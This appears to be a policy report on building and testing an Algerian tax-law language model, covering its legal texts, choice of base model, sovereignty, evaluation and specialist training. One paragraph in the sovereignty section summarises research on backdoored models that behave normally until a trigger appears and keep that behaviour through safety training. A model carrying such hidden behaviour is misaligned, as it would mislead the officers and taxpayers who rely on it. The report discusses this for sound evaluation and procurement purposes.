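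An even closer example for the project is the special scheme for people who want to voluntarily put their tax affairs in order. Article 93 of the 2026 finance law created it, and it closes on 31 December 2026, as does the scheme for clearing tax debts under article 122, according to Ennahar's *بيان هام من المديرية العامة للضرائب* (2026). The model is due seven weeks later and will recommend both expired schemes if nobody has entered the end date.

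The text of article 93 alone isn't enough, even for 2026, because in July the finance minister, Abdelkrim Bouzered, signed a decree that widened the group of people who could use the voluntary scheme, as Echorouk's *Expanding the list of beneficiaries of the exceptional procedure for voluntary tax settlement* (2026) reported. Updating the model once a year, after each finance law, would miss such changes. The tax directorate also changes practical rules by announcement. In February it allowed taxpayers who couldn't use Jibayatic during a breakdown to file at the tax collector's office instead, Musa reported. In July it extended several filing deadlines to 30 September, according to an APS report on allAfrica. In November it let large companies offer guarantees instead of paying 20% of a disputed tax bill, according to Echorouk's *تسهيلات جديدة لهؤلاء في تأجيل دفع الضرائب المتنازع عليها!*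 (2026).

The team therefore needs a feed of the directorate's announcements and a label on each text showing its legal rank. A circular can't override a law, but taxpayers can use it to find out what the local office will accept, which is often what they more urgently need to know.

Old versions have to stay in the collection. An officer who checks a 2024 return in February 2027 needs the law as it stood in 2024. A sensible order of work would be:

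1. Collect the official texts from the gazette and the tax directorate.
2. Extract the words from the files and compare them with the printed page.
3. Split the texts into articles, without separating a rule from its exceptions.
4. Add start and end dates, and link each article to the laws that changed it.
5. Match the Arabic and French versions, article by article.
6. Have a tax specialist approve each version before it enters the index.

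Step 2 is harder than it sounds. Automatic extraction from the French edition of the 2024 finance law, the Journal officiel de la République algérienne's *Loi de finances 2024* (2024), turns the gazette's title into "JJOOUURRNNAALL OOFFFFIICCIIEELL" and prints the word "abonnement" (subscription) backwards, as "TNEMENNOBA". The file of the gazette's *Loi de finance 2023* (2022) has the same faults. These are harmless on a title page, but in a table of tax rates a doubled digit would turn 5% into 55%. Arabic files can be worse because the letters run from right to left while the numbers run from left to right.

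### Arabic or French?

Both of those French editions are labelled "traduction française", and the gazette sells the Arabic edition as the original, so the Arabic text is the one to trust if the versions differ. But the label is not a legal rule for resolving conflicts, so the tax directorate's lawyers should confirm in writing which version prevails, including for older laws and for circulars that an official may have drafted in French.

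Many Algerian accountants and tax officers work in French, so the tool would be much less useful without the French translation. It can search both versions and answer in the language of the question. When an answer affects what a person owes, the tool should show the Arabic article next to it.

If the French and Arabic versions of an article give different dates or percentages, the model shouldn't choose one without warning the user. The specialist who matches the versions in step 5 can mark the conflict so that the program can show a warning. A list of these conflicts would be valuable to the tax directorate even if the model performed poorly.

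### Choosing a base model

The base model must handle formal Arabic and French well and keep track of the content of long legal articles. Its licence must allow government use. The table lists some plausible small models from 2025. Their developers release new versions often, so the committee should treat the list as a starting point and test the current release of each model family.

| Model | Developer | Arabic | French | Reason to test it |
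|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba, China | Yes, including Moroccan and Tunisian | Yes | Wide range of languages |
| Ministral 3 8B | Mistral, France | Yes | Yes, a main language | French legal and administrative style |
| Apertus 8B | Swiss public universities | Yes | Yes | Documented training data |
| Falcon Arabic 7B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Main focus | Secondary | Arabic vocabulary |
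| ALLaM 7B | Saudi Data and AI Authority | Main focus | Not a main language | Formal Arabic |
| Fanar 9B | Qatar Computing Research Institute | Main focus | Not a main language | Arabic from the Gulf and beyond |

At least two of the Arabic-focused models are seriously weak in French. Arabic-focused models also tend to be trained on more material from the Gulf and the Levant than from Algeria, and legal terms differ between Arab countries. A general model with strong French may do better overall, particularly with retrieval, because the articles it is given will contain the Algerian terms. This is only an expectation, since I know of no published test of any of these models on Algerian tax law. The committee could settle it in a week by asking all six models the same questions.

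It should include larger models in that test. The computation above used 8 billion parameters because training cost rises with size, but a team that relies on retrieval doesn't need to train a model. One server with eight H100s can run a model with 70 billion parameters, and larger models are usually better at handling an article with four exceptions.

Algerian dialect is harder because it mixes Arabic with French and Tamazight, and people often type it in Latin letters, with digits for the sounds French lacks. A shopkeeper may ask "ch7al nkhalles?" (how much do I pay?), where the 7 stands for an Arabic *h*. Qwen3's list of supported languages includes Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic but not Algerian. Support for these neighbouring dialects should help, especially in the west and east of the country.

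Atlas-Chat, a 2024 project for Moroccan Arabic, is the best precedent for adapting a model to a Maghrebi dialect. Its researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2, and their 9-billion-parameter version beat a 13-billion-parameter model by 13% on a general-knowledge test in Moroccan Arabic. General models have improved greatly since then, so the advantage may now be smaller. But the project showed that a small team can adapt a foreign model to a dialect with few written texts.

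A simpler solution for tax questions is for the program to rewrite the shopkeeper's question in standard Arabic or French, show it to him, and search only after he confirms that this is what he meant. The model then needs to understand dialect but not write it well.

The model could also misread amounts of money. Ennahar gave the proposed wealth-tax threshold as 80 million dinars in its article and as "8 billion" in the headline. Both figures are right, because Algerians often count large sums in centimes, and there are 100 centimes in a dinar. A model that reads "8 billion" as dinars is wrong by a factor of 100, and the user may not notice. The program should restate every amount in dinars before it answers.

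Tamazight has been an official language since 2016, so there is a good case for including it. But a model has much less Tamazight text to learn from, and that text is spread over several regional varieties and three alphabets. The gazette's subscription form offers the Arabic original, with or without the French translation, but no Tamazight edition. Any answer in Tamazight would therefore be the model's own translation of a legal text, with no official wording to compare it against. I would leave Tamazight out of the February version and ask Tamazight-speaking tax specialists to build a glossary first. The drawback is that people who are most comfortable in Tamazight would get the service last, as often happens.

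### Would an adapted foreign model be sovereign?

The August roadmap promised sovereign government models. According to Echorouk's *اجتماع تنسيقي لتنفيذ الخطة الاستراتيجية في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the ministry wanted to strengthen "technological sovereignty" and expand AI use in public services, following leading examples abroad. MEA Tech Watch's *Algeria advances national AI strategy with inter-ministerial implementation roadmap* noted that these models had no assigned service or date. The tax-law model is the first candidate, though the ministry didn't call it sovereign in October.

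The ministry for the knowledge economy and start-ups has similar ambitions. Its minister, Noureddine Ouadah, said in Medea on 10 March 2026 that it was working on AI models "tailored to the country's specificities", according to APS's *Toward developing AI models tailored to Algeria's specificities* (2026). El Khabar's *واضح يدعو إلى تطوير نماذج ذكاء اصطناعي محلية* (2026) reports that seven months later, at an e-commerce trade fair, he called local models built by Algerians the challenge of the day. That sounds more like a call to start than a report of progress, but he was speaking to shops and start-ups and may have meant different models. Neither article mentions the tax-law model, which the language-model committee presented ten days after the fair.

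Tailoring a model to Algeria and making it sovereign are different goals. A foreign company could build a model that suits Algeria well but switch it off at any time, and a model that Algeria trained entirely by itself could still handle Algerian tax law badly.

The argument for calling an adapted model sovereign is based on what the state controls. Once engineers have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back or see the questions that officers ask. Algerian engineers can change the model's behaviour, and they can replace the model if they have kept the texts and test questions separate from it. This comes close to the standard of Côte d'Ivoire's digital minister, who asked for the ability to understand, control and change a technology. Qatar evidently accepts the approach, as its national Fanar project includes one model trained from scratch and another built on Google's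 Gemma 2.

Training from scratch wouldn't bring full independence either, because the GPUs and most of the text would still be imported. محمد سليم قلالة (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي حاسم في مسألة الخيارات اللغوية!*, argued that every large model, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, depends on data that are about 90% English. He gives one figure for all models, though the share surely varies between them. But he is right that an Algerian team would need a lot of foreign text, because there isn't enough Algerian text to train a capable model.

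The main objection to the label concerns the word "understand". Most developers don't publish their training data, so Algerian engineers can't find out why a model gives one reading of a legal term rather than another. They also can't easily rule out hidden behaviour. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a certain trigger appeared in the question, and found that standard safety training didn't reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Nobody has shown that a foreign developer has planted such behaviour in a public model to influence tax advice, and tax advice would be an odd target. The concern would be much more serious if the model were later used for police or defence work.

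The other objection is that a country which only adapts models depends on foreign developers to keep publishing good ones. If they stop, its current model will still work but slowly fall behind, and the country will have no engineers with experience training a new one from scratch.

| Can the state... | Rented closed model | Adapted open-weight model | Model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
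| Run it on its own computers? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Keep it if the developer withdraws? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change its behaviour? | Within the supplier's limits | Yes | Yes |
| Know what text it learned from? | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Build the next generation alone? | No | No | Perhaps |

The first three rows matter most for tax law, and an adapted model does as well on them as one trained from scratch. I think "sovereign" fairly describes how an adapted model would be run, but not where it came from. The label would fit better if the model were adapted from Apertus, because its developers documented the training data and published the code.

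Morocco is having the same argument, with more emphasis on where the technology comes from. Its slogan, "AI Made in Morocco", expresses a wish to design the technology as well as use it, according to Senhaji's *IA : le Maroc veut être aussi du côté des concepteurs* (2026). In November its AI minister, Ahmed Rahhou, announced an open-source Moroccan language model for 2027, Alyaoum24 reported in *وزير الذكاء الاصطناعي يعلن إطلاق نموذج لغوي مغربي مفتوح المصدر خلال سنة 2027* (2026). The word "Moroccan" leaves open whether engineers will train the model from scratch or build on someone else's. If Morocco publishes the weights, Algerian engineers could download them too, and Moroccan dialect is close enough to Algerian to make that worthwhile.

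The Algerian ministry could avoid most of the dispute by naming the base model on the day it delivers its own. This would also help outsiders check the licence and look up known weaknesses. With some base models, the team would have little choice. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a model built on it to begin that model's name with "Llama".

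## Testing the tax-law model before officials rely on it

How accurate the tax-law model has to be depends on how people will use its answers. Officers and taxpayers would both use it for some mix of the four tasks in the table, so the tax directorate can write the test before anyone decides whether to open the model to the public. The table lists the tasks by how much harm an error would do, from least to most.

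| Use | What a wrong answer does | Who can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an article | Wastes time, or hides an exemption | The officer, on reading the article |
| Explaining a rule | An officer repeats the mistake in many files | A colleague who knows that tax |
| Calculating a liability | Someone pays too much or too little | An ordinary tax program |
| Drafting a reply to a taxpayer | The taxpayer acts on it and may miss a deadline | Only the officer who signs it |

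In February, the directorate could approve the model for finding articles of law and withhold approval for other tasks. *TaxPraBen* (2026), a test of language models on Chinese tax practice, has separate scores for tasks such as reciting rules, reading documents and calculating tax. A single average would hide the fact that a model finds articles well but can't calculate tax.

If the service opens to the public, the ranking changes, because a bad explanation can do as much damage as a bad letter when no officer reads the answer first.

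The directorate should also define a serious error before it sees any results, since it will be tempted to choose a lenient definition afterwards. A workable definition is a wrong answer that would change how much a person owes, a deadline or a right of appeal.

### Invented citations, and real ones that don't fit

Early language models often invented legal sources. In a 2024 study of questions about US federal court cases, the rate of invented or false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Retrieval helped, but commercial legal research tools that used it still gave such answers to 17% to 33% of queries, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Vendors had advertised some of these tools as free of hallucinations.

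*Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so the committee has to measure the rate for whichever model it chooses.

The Algerian project can easily block invented article numbers, because a retrieval system has a list of every article in its collection and a few lines of code can reject an answer that cites anything else. That check misses answers that cite a real article that doesn't support them. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should therefore examine whether the source supports the claim for the right jurisdiction and date.

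A second AI model can do some of this checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether five models could find them. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right, was only 55%. These figures imply that only about four in ten of its warnings were right. An officer who gets that many false alarms will soon stop reading the warnings.

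### The test, in order

Tax officials should base the test questions on their own work, with invented names and amounts. Someone outside the team building the model should keep the questions from the engineers, who would otherwise adjust the model to fit them, even without meaning to. Once the engineers have used a question to fix a fault, they should move it to the training examples, and an official should write a new one.

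Asking a language model to write the questions is faster but less reliable. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, used one to write 697 questions about changes in German law. Legal experts rejected 385 of them, some because the change did not affect the answer and others because the answer was legally wrong.

Every question needs a date. Two specialists each work out the answer independently, using the official text in force on that date, and settle any disagreement before putting the question to the model. They then give separate marks for the model's conclusion, its reasoning, the article it chose and the version of that article it used.

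The German study shows why conclusions and reasoning should be marked separately. Its 312 remaining questions covered six statutes, including the income tax act and the fiscal code, and 115 of the questions depended on amendments made after the models' training. Without the legal text, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of those 115 but never with fully correct reasoning. Many of the questions had two possible answers, so guessing would have done about as well. When a program supplied only the versions of the law in force on the relevant date, the model reached the right conclusion on 83%, but its reasoning was fully correct on no more than half. Algeria's test should ask for amounts, deadlines and article numbers, which are much harder to guess than "yes" or "no".

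Prior and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to mark the answers, and compared its marks with a legal expert's on 192 of them. The two agreed closely on conclusions but much less on whether an answer cited the right provisions. Officials can leave marking the conclusions to a program, with spot checks, but should mark the citations themselves.

The next step is to test the model with matched questions in Arabic and French. An official who works easily in both languages writes each pair, so that the facts are identical and neither version reads like a translation. Arabic legal tests are still scarce. *ALARB* (2025) offers more than 13,000 structured legal cases in Arabic and reports that a 12-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on them rivalled GPT-4o's performance. This is encouraging for a small Algerian model, but arguing a legal case is a different task from answering a tax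 question, and the result doesn't show whether a model would give the same answer in French.

The questions in the fourth group have no proper answer. The law may have no rule that applies, the user may have left out a fact, or two facts may conflict. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested the last two problems on six recent models, using 91 invented US tax cases. When a necessary number was removed, such as a taxpayer's income, the strongest models usually declined to answer. When a contradiction was added, for example that a couple filed both jointly and separately, the four most accurate models gave the answer to the original case 63% to 76% of the time, without indicating that anything was wrong.

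When the researchers asked the same four models, in a separate request, only to check the facts, the models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Blocking the answer whenever this check found a conflict lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most about five percentage points. The Algerian team could add such a check in a day or two.

Some questions should also contain a false legal assumption, because *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* warns that a model may accept a layperson's mistake and build on it. For example, a taxpayer might ask how to bring a dispute before the wilaya conciliation commission, and the model should reply that the commission no longer exists. Examiners must also count needless refusals, or a model that never answers would get a perfect score on these questions.

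Tax calculations need a strict standard. Four of the six models that Sadowski and Chudziak tested came within 10% of the correct tax on 89% to 97% of the sound cases. The best of them, GPT-5 mini, fell from 97% to 88% when its answers had to be within 1%. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered without step-by-step reasoning at their default settings and came within 10% on only 30% and 18% of cases. Even a 10% margin is too loose for a tax bill. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) has a better rule, which counts a return as correct only if every line matches the result of a conventional tax program. The Algerian model should pick out the facts and let such a program do the arithmetic, and the test would then be whether it picked out the right facts.

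The last step is to compare the model with a general model that gets the same questions and the same articles. It is best to agree on this comparison in advance because the result can embarrass the builders. For *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 28 billion parameters for German tax law and tested it on 115 university exam questions. It earned 28% of the marks. General models of roughly its size earned 18% to 23%, but DeepSeek-R1, a general model 24 times larger, earned 39%. These models are old, and scores would be higher today. The result is still relevant because specialised training helped a small model but did not bring it level with a much larger one. If the general model also does better in Algiers, the directorate should use it and keep the collection of tax texts, which is the more valuable part of the project.

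When the model fails a question, the engineers can give it the right article by hand and ask again. If it then answers correctly, the search was at fault. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used this method on ten models with web search, testing them on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. It traced 72% of the failures to retrieval. The best model scored 78%, while five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of the questions. Tax officers in Algiers should also take the test, so that the directorate can compare the model with what it would replace.

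### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the model answers 285 of 300 questions correctly, or 95%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. This gives 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 92.5% and 97.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

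To be confident that the model's true accuracy is above 95%, the directorate should ask for at least 292 correct answers out of 300, or about 97%. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would score that high by luck less than one time in twenty.

If the test finds no serious errors, the formula doesn't work for them because it gives a margin of zero. If the true rate of serious errors is *r*, the chance of seeing none in 300 questions is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%. The model could therefore pass the test without a serious error and still make one in about every hundred answers, or about 500 a year if officers asked it 50,000 questions.

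To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the model would have to answer about 3,000 questions without a serious error. Writing them at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours, not counting the time to check the answers. The directorate can't do that by February, so a good test result can't justify sending replies that no officer has read.

Each part of the test has a wider margin of error than the whole. For 60 calculations with the same 95% score, the margin is about 5.5 points. Examiners also learn little more from ten versions of one question about value-added tax than from one version. These margins are valid only if the test questions resemble the ones people will ask, which is hard to know before the service opens.

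The language comparison depends only on the pairs with different results. In a test of 300 pairs, the model might get 20 right only in French and 8 right only in Arabic. If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen in about 4 tests out of 100. The directorate would therefore have good reason to look for a weakness in Arabic, even though the overall scores would differ by only four percentage points.

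### The right article with last year's rate

A model can cite the correct article and still be wrong if it uses an outdated version. The 2022 finance law replaced the income tax scale in article 104 of the direct tax code, the first change to the scale since the finance law for 2008, according to PwC (2022). The table gives the bands that apply to a taxable income of 600,000 dinars, without special allowances.

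| Rate band | Old scale | Scale from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | Up to 120,000 | Up to 240,000 |
| Next band | 20% up to 360,000 | 23% up to 480,000 |
| Band after that | 30% up to 1,440,000 | 27% up to 960,000 |
| Tax on 600,000 dinars | 120,000 | 87,600 |

A model whose training ended in December 2021 might give an officer a figure of 120,000 dinars for the tax on 600,000 dinars earned in 2022, citing article 104. That article does contain the income tax scale, so a program that checks citations would approve the answer. An experienced officer might approve it too, after working with the old rates for 14 years. The taxpayer would then pay 32,400 dinars too much, or 37% more than the correct amount.

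Dated retrieval should prevent this. The program finds the year 2022 in the question, excludes the version of article 104 that expired at the end of 2021, and gives the model the new one. If the question has no year, the program prompts the user for one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the relevant year is generally the year the events happened, rather than the year of the question.

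The German study also included 113 questions that required an older version of the law. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right conclusion on 35% of them from memory, 64% with web search and about 80% with a retrieval system that filtered by date. Accuracy with web search was lower for older events than for recent ones. In a smaller trial, removing the date filter from the retrieval system reduced accuracy substantially.

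But someone has to match each date with the legal text in force at the time. An amending law usually states only what changes, as *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out, so an editor has to merge it into the existing article. Language models can't yet do this reliably. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which they produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. A mistake at this stage would be worse than an outdated model, because every later answer based on that text would state the wrong rule even when the date was correct.

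A new test after each finance law would catch such mistakes, and would also catch a model that answers from its training data instead of the text it receives. Officials would list the provisions that changed and write two questions for each, one dated before the change and one after. For article 104, the correct answers would be 120,000 dinars for 2021 and 87,600 for 2022, and a model that gave the same amount for both years would fail. The team would also repeat a sample of the old questions, since an update can cause errors on questions the model used to answer correctly.

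The first such test is due almost immediately. The lower house of parliament adopted the 2027 finance bill in mid-November, and the upper house planned to vote on it on 3 December, according to L'Expression's *Ce que propose le PLF 2027*. That evening, the upper house's speaker praised the "2027 Finance Act", according to APS's *2027 Finance Act embodies State’s will to safeguard purchasing power*.

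The bill would lower the wealth tax threshold and tax the part of a fortune between 80 and 120 million dinars at 0.20%, according to L'Expression's *L’Algérien est riche à partir de 80 millions de dinars*. Someone with 90 million dinars would owe nothing under the 2026 rules and 20,000 dinars under the new ones. Someone with 150 million would owe 170,000 dinars under the new rules, because the part between 120 and 200 million would be taxed at 0.30%. Parliament may have changed the clause, so the officials who write these questions should take the final figures from the gazette.

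This tax is a particularly good test because its threshold keeps changing. The tax information service Orbitax recorded a proposal in 2012 to raise it from 30 to 50 million dinars.

The test should also cover changes that don't involve tax rates. Small businesses that pay the flat tax will have to file and pay online under the 2027 bill, so one question should be about paper forms. Another should cover the voluntary settlement scheme after its closing date. The scheme is popular, and tax offices were already crowded with applicants in August, according to an APS report on allAfrica.

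### What Canada's tax agency learned

The best-documented warning from a tax authority concerns Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's public chatbot. Auditors asked it six tax questions in 2025 and it answered two correctly, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Other public AI tools got five right. Charlie was then rule-based rather than generative, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so its score is weak evidence about language models.

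Six questions are also too few to estimate accuracy precisely. Two correct answers out of six are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 4% to 78%, and five out of six with anything from 36% to nearly 100%.

The auditors' test of human staff was much larger, with 167 calls to the agency's contact centres. Staff accurately answered just 17% of general questions about individual taxes and 54% of those about business taxes. These results are a serious argument for releasing an imperfect model, because human staff may be less accurate. But a model can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas different officers make different mistakes.

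After the audit, the agency replaced Charlie's old system with generative AI. The new version scored about 90% in the agency's own tests before release, but its accuracy with real users was still unverified, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. Outsiders can't judge that score without knowing how many questions were asked and what counted as a correct answer. Algeria's tax directorate should publish both details with its own test result.

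Heavy use isn't evidence of accuracy. Liu and colleagues note in *CIVI* that chatbots at the US tax, social security and public health agencies have handled more than 70 million interactions. They also describe New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told small businesses that they could fire employees for reporting harassment.

### Officers who trust the tool too much

The obvious safeguard is to have an officer check every answer. It works less well than it sounds, because a model that is right 95% of the time gives an officer 19 good answers for every bad one. After a few weeks, signing without reading looks like a sensible way to clear the queue. Professional legal tools invite the same habit. In October 2026, a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, according to *Commit or Abstain?*

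Reviewers make mistakes even when checking is their whole job. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of chatbot answers about Portugal, the human evaluators sometimes confused or merged the criteria they were supposed to apply. At the Canadian agency, quality reviewers rated every business tax call in one sample accurate and complete. The auditors went over the same reviews and found that 90% of the calls were accurate and only half were complete.

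The directorate can measure this weakness during a trial by slipping wrong drafts into officers' work and counting how many they correct. A supervisor would stop the planted errors before they reached a taxpayer. If 5% of the model's drafts are wrong and officers catch 80% of the errors, about 1% of the replies sent will be wrong. If officers catch only half, 2.5% will be wrong. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so these estimates may be too low.

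The screen should show the full article beside the model's draft and make the officer mark the sentence that supports the answer. For a large assessment or a penalty, a second officer should work out the result without seeing the draft.

Officers also need time to check the model's answers. When the Canadian agency evaluated its agents, accuracy and completeness counted for 9% of the evaluation, while call times and keeping to the schedule counted for 45%. If Algeria's directorate judges its officers by the number of files they close, they will learn to trust the model regardless of their training.

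### Records of advice and a taxpayer's appeal

For each reply, the directorate should keep the question, the tax year, the versions of the articles the program retrieved, the version of the model, the draft, the officer's changes and the final text. These records contain personal data, so the usual access rules apply. The Canadian auditors found that when reviewers discovered an inaccurate answer, nobody corrected what the caller had been told. With these records, the directorate could find everyone who received the same wrong advice and send them a second letter correcting it.

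A letter to a taxpayer that relies on the model should name the officer responsible, cite the article of law and its date, disclose that AI helped to draft it, and explain how to ask for a human review and how long the taxpayer has to appeal. The reviewing officer should start from the taxpayer's file and the official text, because asking the model the same question again would probably produce the same mistake.

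In Algeria, someone who disputes a tax assessment normally complains to the tax administration first and can then go to the administrative court. Taxpayers can also ask for leniency on penalties through a *recours gracieux*. A 2015 law extended this option to some penalties for fraud, according to CMS's *Principales mesures fiscales et douanières de la loi de finances complémentaire*. A request for leniency might suit a trader who paid too little because she followed wrong advice from the model. She would still owe the tax but could ask the directorate to drop the penalty.

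However, leniency depends on the directorate's goodwill, and no announced rule protects a taxpayer who relied on the model. Before launch, the directorate could adopt a rule that cancels penalties and late-payment charges for anyone who gave the model the correct facts and followed its written answer. The directorate would then bear part of the cost of the model's errors, which would give it a good reason to test the model properly.

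## Training specialists and organising research

Building and checking systems like the tax-law model requires specialists, and Algeria told the UN in 2025 that it had too few. The higher education ministry is planning doctoral schools to train researchers. Two other ministries launched a 12-week course in April 2026 for people who want to use existing AI tools.

### The doctoral school and its 102 places

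On 20 October 2026, the doctoral committee presented its plan for a national doctoral school covering all fields of AI and further schools for the priority sectors. The ministry's communiqué in L'Expression lists these sectors as health, energy, water, transport, agriculture and public administration. This is the closest thing to an official list so far. Unlike the lists in the trade press, it includes a sector that covers the tax-law model, namely public administration.

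The first step is a competition for 102 places at a doctoral school that joins three national computing schools, in Algiers, Béjaïa and Sidi Bel Abbès. Nasreddine (2026), in *نحو إطلاق مسابقة دكتوراه تضم 3 مدارس عليا في الإعلام الآلي*, treats this joint school as the national one, but the ministry's wording could also mean a separate school within the wider plan.

In Algeria, a doctoral school lets several institutions train doctoral students together. A ministerial decision of August 2022 sets the general rules. A second decision accredits the institutions and sets the number of places for the year, according to Djillali Liabès University of Sidi Bel Abbès' *Announcement of a national competition within the framework of doctoral schools*. For 2025–2026, that decision came on 29 November. The equivalent document for the AI school would show how the ministry divided the 102 places.

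An equal split would give each school 34 doctoral places, a big increase for at least one of them. The computing school in Béjaïa, ESTIN (2024), advertised eight in AI for 2024–2025. But the ministry has recent experience with doctoral schools of a similar size. One for the energy transition offered 63 places in a competition at the University of Djelfa, according to L'Expression's *63 postes de doctorat à Djelfa*. The energy transition school overlaps with the planned AI school for energy, so the two could share supervisors.

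### Has the competition opened?

On Saturday 5 December, 1,574 candidates took part in a national competition for doctoral places in AI and "virtual teaching systems" at USTHB, the science and technology university in Bab Ezzouar, Algiers. Le Courrier d'Algérie's *1 574 candidats en lice pour le premier concours national de doctorat* (2026) called it the first of its kind.

The date and national scale match what the ministry promised in October. USTHB is large enough to host an exam for the three computing schools, though it isn't one of them. However, the October communiqué didn't mention virtual teaching systems. The ministry may have held one exam for two doctoral schools, or this may have been a different competition and the one for the 102 places is still to come. If all 1,574 candidates were competing for the 102 places, there were about 15 candidates per place.

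If it was the same competition, the ministry held the exam 46 days after the announcement. In 2024–2025, ESTIN held its exam 64 days after the order that authorised its places.

The word "first" is also a slight overstatement. The national schools of AI and mathematics held doctoral competitions on 9 July, and the cybersecurity school held one two days later. A notice from the Université de Tiaret described these competitions as national too, with some places for the AI and mathematics schools' own graduates and others for outside candidates. The minister wanted to support the first graduating class at Sidi Abdellah, according to the University of M'sila's *National competition for admission to doctoral programs in the national higher schools*. ENSIA, the AI school there, held its graduation ceremony ten days before its exam.

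### Who will supervise the students?

The ministry hasn't said who will supervise the students. With three students per supervisor, the first intake of 102 needs 34 supervisors. If the school admits 102 students every year and each takes three years, by the third year it will have 306 students and need 102 supervisors. The staff of the three computing schools are the obvious candidates, but they already teach engineering students.

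Algerian researchers abroad, some of whom already sit on the state's advisory bodies, could help supervise students. Joint supervision would work better than supervision entirely from abroad, because a professor in Montreal can discuss a student's results by video every week, but someone in Béjaïa still has to find the student a desk, data and time on a GPU.

The sector schools need supervisors who know the sector, in addition to AI researchers. If a student wants to predict leaks in a city's water pipes, for example, an AI researcher can judge the model, but only a water engineer would notice if half the recorded leaks were really broken meters. The water company also has to provide its repair records and later send crews where the model predicts leaks, or even a good thesis may save no water.

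ESTIN's 2024–2025 entrance exam included a paper in advanced algorithms. This is a sensible way to choose computer scientists, but an agronomist with ten years of crop data would probably fail it. The sector schools could reserve some places for people from their sector and teach them computing after admission.

### Twelve weeks at El Rahmania

The October communiqué did not mention the continuing training committee, so the best evidence on short courses comes from a programme that predates the committee. Nacima Arhab, the minister for vocational training, and Noureddine Ouadah, the minister for start-ups, launched it on 26 April 2026 at a vocational institute in El Rahmania, Algiers. Njoya (2026), in *National AI Program Positions Algeria for Digital Growth*, reported that participants spend eight weeks in intensive classes and four on real projects, often with start-ups. Instructor training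 had begun on 15 January. The institute also has an incubator for participants who want to start a company.

The programme is for people who will apply AI in companies, rather than for researchers. Njoya didn't report the entry requirements or the number of places. The programme provides 240 hours of teaching, at 30 hours a week for eight weeks. That is enough for someone who can already program to learn to prepare data, connect an existing model to a collection of documents and test its answers. A beginner would need much of that time to learn programming.

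A first group that started on launch day would have finished around 19 July, and a second around 11 October. The vocational training ministry should therefore know by now how many people enrolled, finished and found work. Neither the October communiqué nor Nasreddine's longer account of the meeting includes these figures, which is not very surprising because the programme belongs to another ministry.

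That division could leave Algeria with two sets of short courses and two certificates, because the August roadmap also promised intensive courses with the universities. Employers would find it easier to trust one common final test, whichever ministry taught the course.

Many public employees need much less than 12 weeks of training. A tax officer who will use the tax-law model has to know when to distrust it and how to check an article's date. Two days of practice on real mistakes would cover that, but the officer shouldn't then be counted as an "AI specialist" in the statistics.

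### Can Algeria train 50,000 specialists by 2030?

From the announcement on 8 September 2026 to the end of 2030 there are about 4.3 years, so the target requires

50,000 / 4.3 ≈ 11,600 specialists a year

However, universities produce graduates once a year, so only four classes will graduate in that time, in the summers of 2027 to 2030. Each class would need 12,500 people. If "by 2030" means before the year begins, there are three classes, and each would need nearly 16,700.

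ENSIA's first class had 105 graduates after five years of study, ITWeb reported. Four more classes of that size would supply 420 people, less than 1% of the target. The mathematics school at the same site had another 50 graduates, according to L'Expression's *L'Algérie a ses ingénieurs en IA*. Some of them will probably go into AI.

At the other extreme, some sources cite more than 57,000 computing students and 74 AI master's programmes. These figures are hard to trace to an official enrolment table, so they are suitable only for a rough calculation. The table uses them to show how much the count depends on the definition. The class sizes are assumptions, and the groups overlap, so the rows shouldn't be added together.

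| Who counts as a specialist | Assumption | Total, 2027–2030 | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| New holders of an AI doctorate | Two intakes of 102 finish in three years | 204 | 0.4% |
| ENSIA engineers | 105 a year | 420 | 0.8% |
| AI master's graduates | 74 programmes with 25 graduates a year each | 7,400 | 15% |
| All computing graduates | 57,000 students, five-year courses, no dropouts | 45,600 | 91% |
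| People who finish a 12-week course | 100 classes of 30, four times a year | 48,000 | 96% |

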